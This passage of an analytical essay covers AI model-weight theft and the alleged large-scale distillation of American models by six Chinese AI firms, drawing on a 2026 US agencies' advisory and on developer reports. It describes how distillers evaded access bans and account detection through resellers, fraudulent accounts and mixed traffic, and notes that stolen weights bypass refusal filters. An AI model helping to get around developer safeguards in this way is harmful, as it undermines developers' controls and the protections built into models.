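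A state thief may also be less dangerous to the public than a criminal one. Banerjee thinks a government would be unlikely to publish a stolen American model, because it would face diplomatic consequences once people knew. It might sell the model to another government, which he guesses could pay $100 million or more, though he doubts the weights are worth that much. Whether the government kept the model or sold it, few parties would have a copy unless somebody stole it again.

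How harmful a shift in national advantage is depends on who is judging. A US official will see Chinese use of an American model as a grave loss, while someone in Brazil may not care which country leads. The theft becomes a wider problem if it contributes to an arms race, or if a government uses the model in weapons or surveillance. Just Security reports dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Those models are free to download, so the military did not need to steal them.

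### Six Chinese companies and their American teachers

US officials accuse DeepSeek and its competitors of obtaining much of their ability from American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers and doesn't require stealing weights. This is the strongest objection to treating weight theft as a distinct risk. If a rival can get most of a model's ability by asking it questions, the rival seems to have little reason to steal the weights.

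On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, including from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around the developers' ban on customers in China. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

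The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the government had directed or coordinated the campaigns.

Some dates in the advisory are puzzling. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek continued to update both models, so the agencies may have meant later versions. But distilling GPT-5 can't explain the original R1, which caused the alarm in Washington.

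The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Raschka, Fable 5 became publicly available around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July. Unless it had earlier access, Moonshot had less than six weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. The answers probably affected only the last stage of training, which can still improve a model a good deal.

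The developers had published their own figures in February. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's staff had written code to get around its restrictions. Lawfare's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. The developers are making the accusations and have a commercial interest in the response, and outsiders cannot check their logs.

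Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily have that many, which helps explain why the accounts were hard to spot. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones. New accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

The data was also cheap. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, Claude wrote 16 billion tokens in all. At $15 per million, which Anthropic charged in 2025 for the output of its mid-range models, that comes to

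16,000 × $15 = $240,000.

Long chains of reasoning could make DeepSeek's actual bill for the answers ten times higher, but it would still be tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. The agencies complained that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. By this estimate, adding what DeepSeek paid for the answers would barely change that figure. The complaint makes more sense if "true cost" means what the American developers spent on the models that produced the answers.

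### China's defence and the law

Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

Chinese officials had given a fuller answer in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

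They are right that the technique is standard. Developers everywhere use large models to train smaller ones, and the US agencies accept this. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and much of what it found was openly published research. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models.

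Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, so a customer who trains a competitor on their models' answers usually breaks a contract. Just Security considers it an open question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, since the developer sells them to anyone who pays. It suggests that charges of unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, has asked Congress to make it a crime to intentionally break a developer's terms by distilling its models.

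American developers trained their own models on text from the internet, often without the writers' permission. That also weakens any claim they make that learning from someone else's output is theft, though it doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts.

The two sides disagree about how much distillation achieved. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a campaign improves a model.

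### What each kind of copying yields

| | Distillation | Stolen weights | Stolen training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the taker get? | An imitation of selected abilities | The model itself | The means to build a model |
| Which models can it reach? | Those the developer offers to customers | Any, including unreleased ones | The methods behind any of them |
| What else does the taker need? | A model to train, and chips for training it | Chips to run it | Chips, data and engineers |
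| Can the developer interfere? | Yes, by closing accounts or altering answers | Not after the copying | Not after the copying |
| Is it illegal in the United States? | Unsettled, but often a breach of contract | Usually | Usually |

For a released model, the objection from distillation is largely right about commercial harm. A competitor can train a good coding assistant on Claude's answers with much less legal risk than a break-in. According to the Reuters investigation, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. But a cheap or free imitation may be good enough to take customers from the developer.

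Distillation is a weaker substitute for stealing weights when someone wants dangerous information. It copies from answers that the developer's filters have let through, and a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents provides little to copy on that subject. Stolen weights contain whatever the model learned in training, including information it would normally refuse to reveal.

The separation isn't complete, because some dangerous skills are close to ordinary ones. Someone who distils a model's ability to find bugs, for example, also gains much of the ability to exploit them. Just Security also cites research suggesting that distilled models can have weaker safeguards than the originals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has said that distillation adds to the risk that AI poses to critical infrastructure. Its members have an interest in saying so, since they are among the companies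 whose models other developers have distilled, but the point is sound.

The difference between stealing a model's weights and distilling the model from its outputs is clearest before release. SecureWorld reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but it could not have queried the model before then. A developer may use its best model internally for months, and during that time an outsider who wants it has to steal the weights.

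A thief could then combine the two methods. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers would obtain an unreleased American model and distil its abilities into smaller, cheaper ones. With the weights on its own machines, the thief could query the model as often as its chips allowed, with no accounts to lose. It would also see the probability the model gave to every possible next word, which teaches a student model more than the finished answer does. The smaller models would need much less hardware, which weakens the argument that only a rich thief can use a frontier model.

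Unlike distillation, training code also reveals the methods behind a model. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may stifle their own innovation and end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A company that stole the code would depend less on the original developer, provided it had the chips and the staff.

Better defences against distillation could make theft more attractive. The September advisory recommends that developers quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued in an April 2026 White House memo that distilled abilities may not hold up as detection improves. Lawfare doubts that the US government's plans will deter anyone. But if they do work, and Washington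 is right about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, open-weight models will fall further behind, and a stolen model will stay ahead of free ones for longer.
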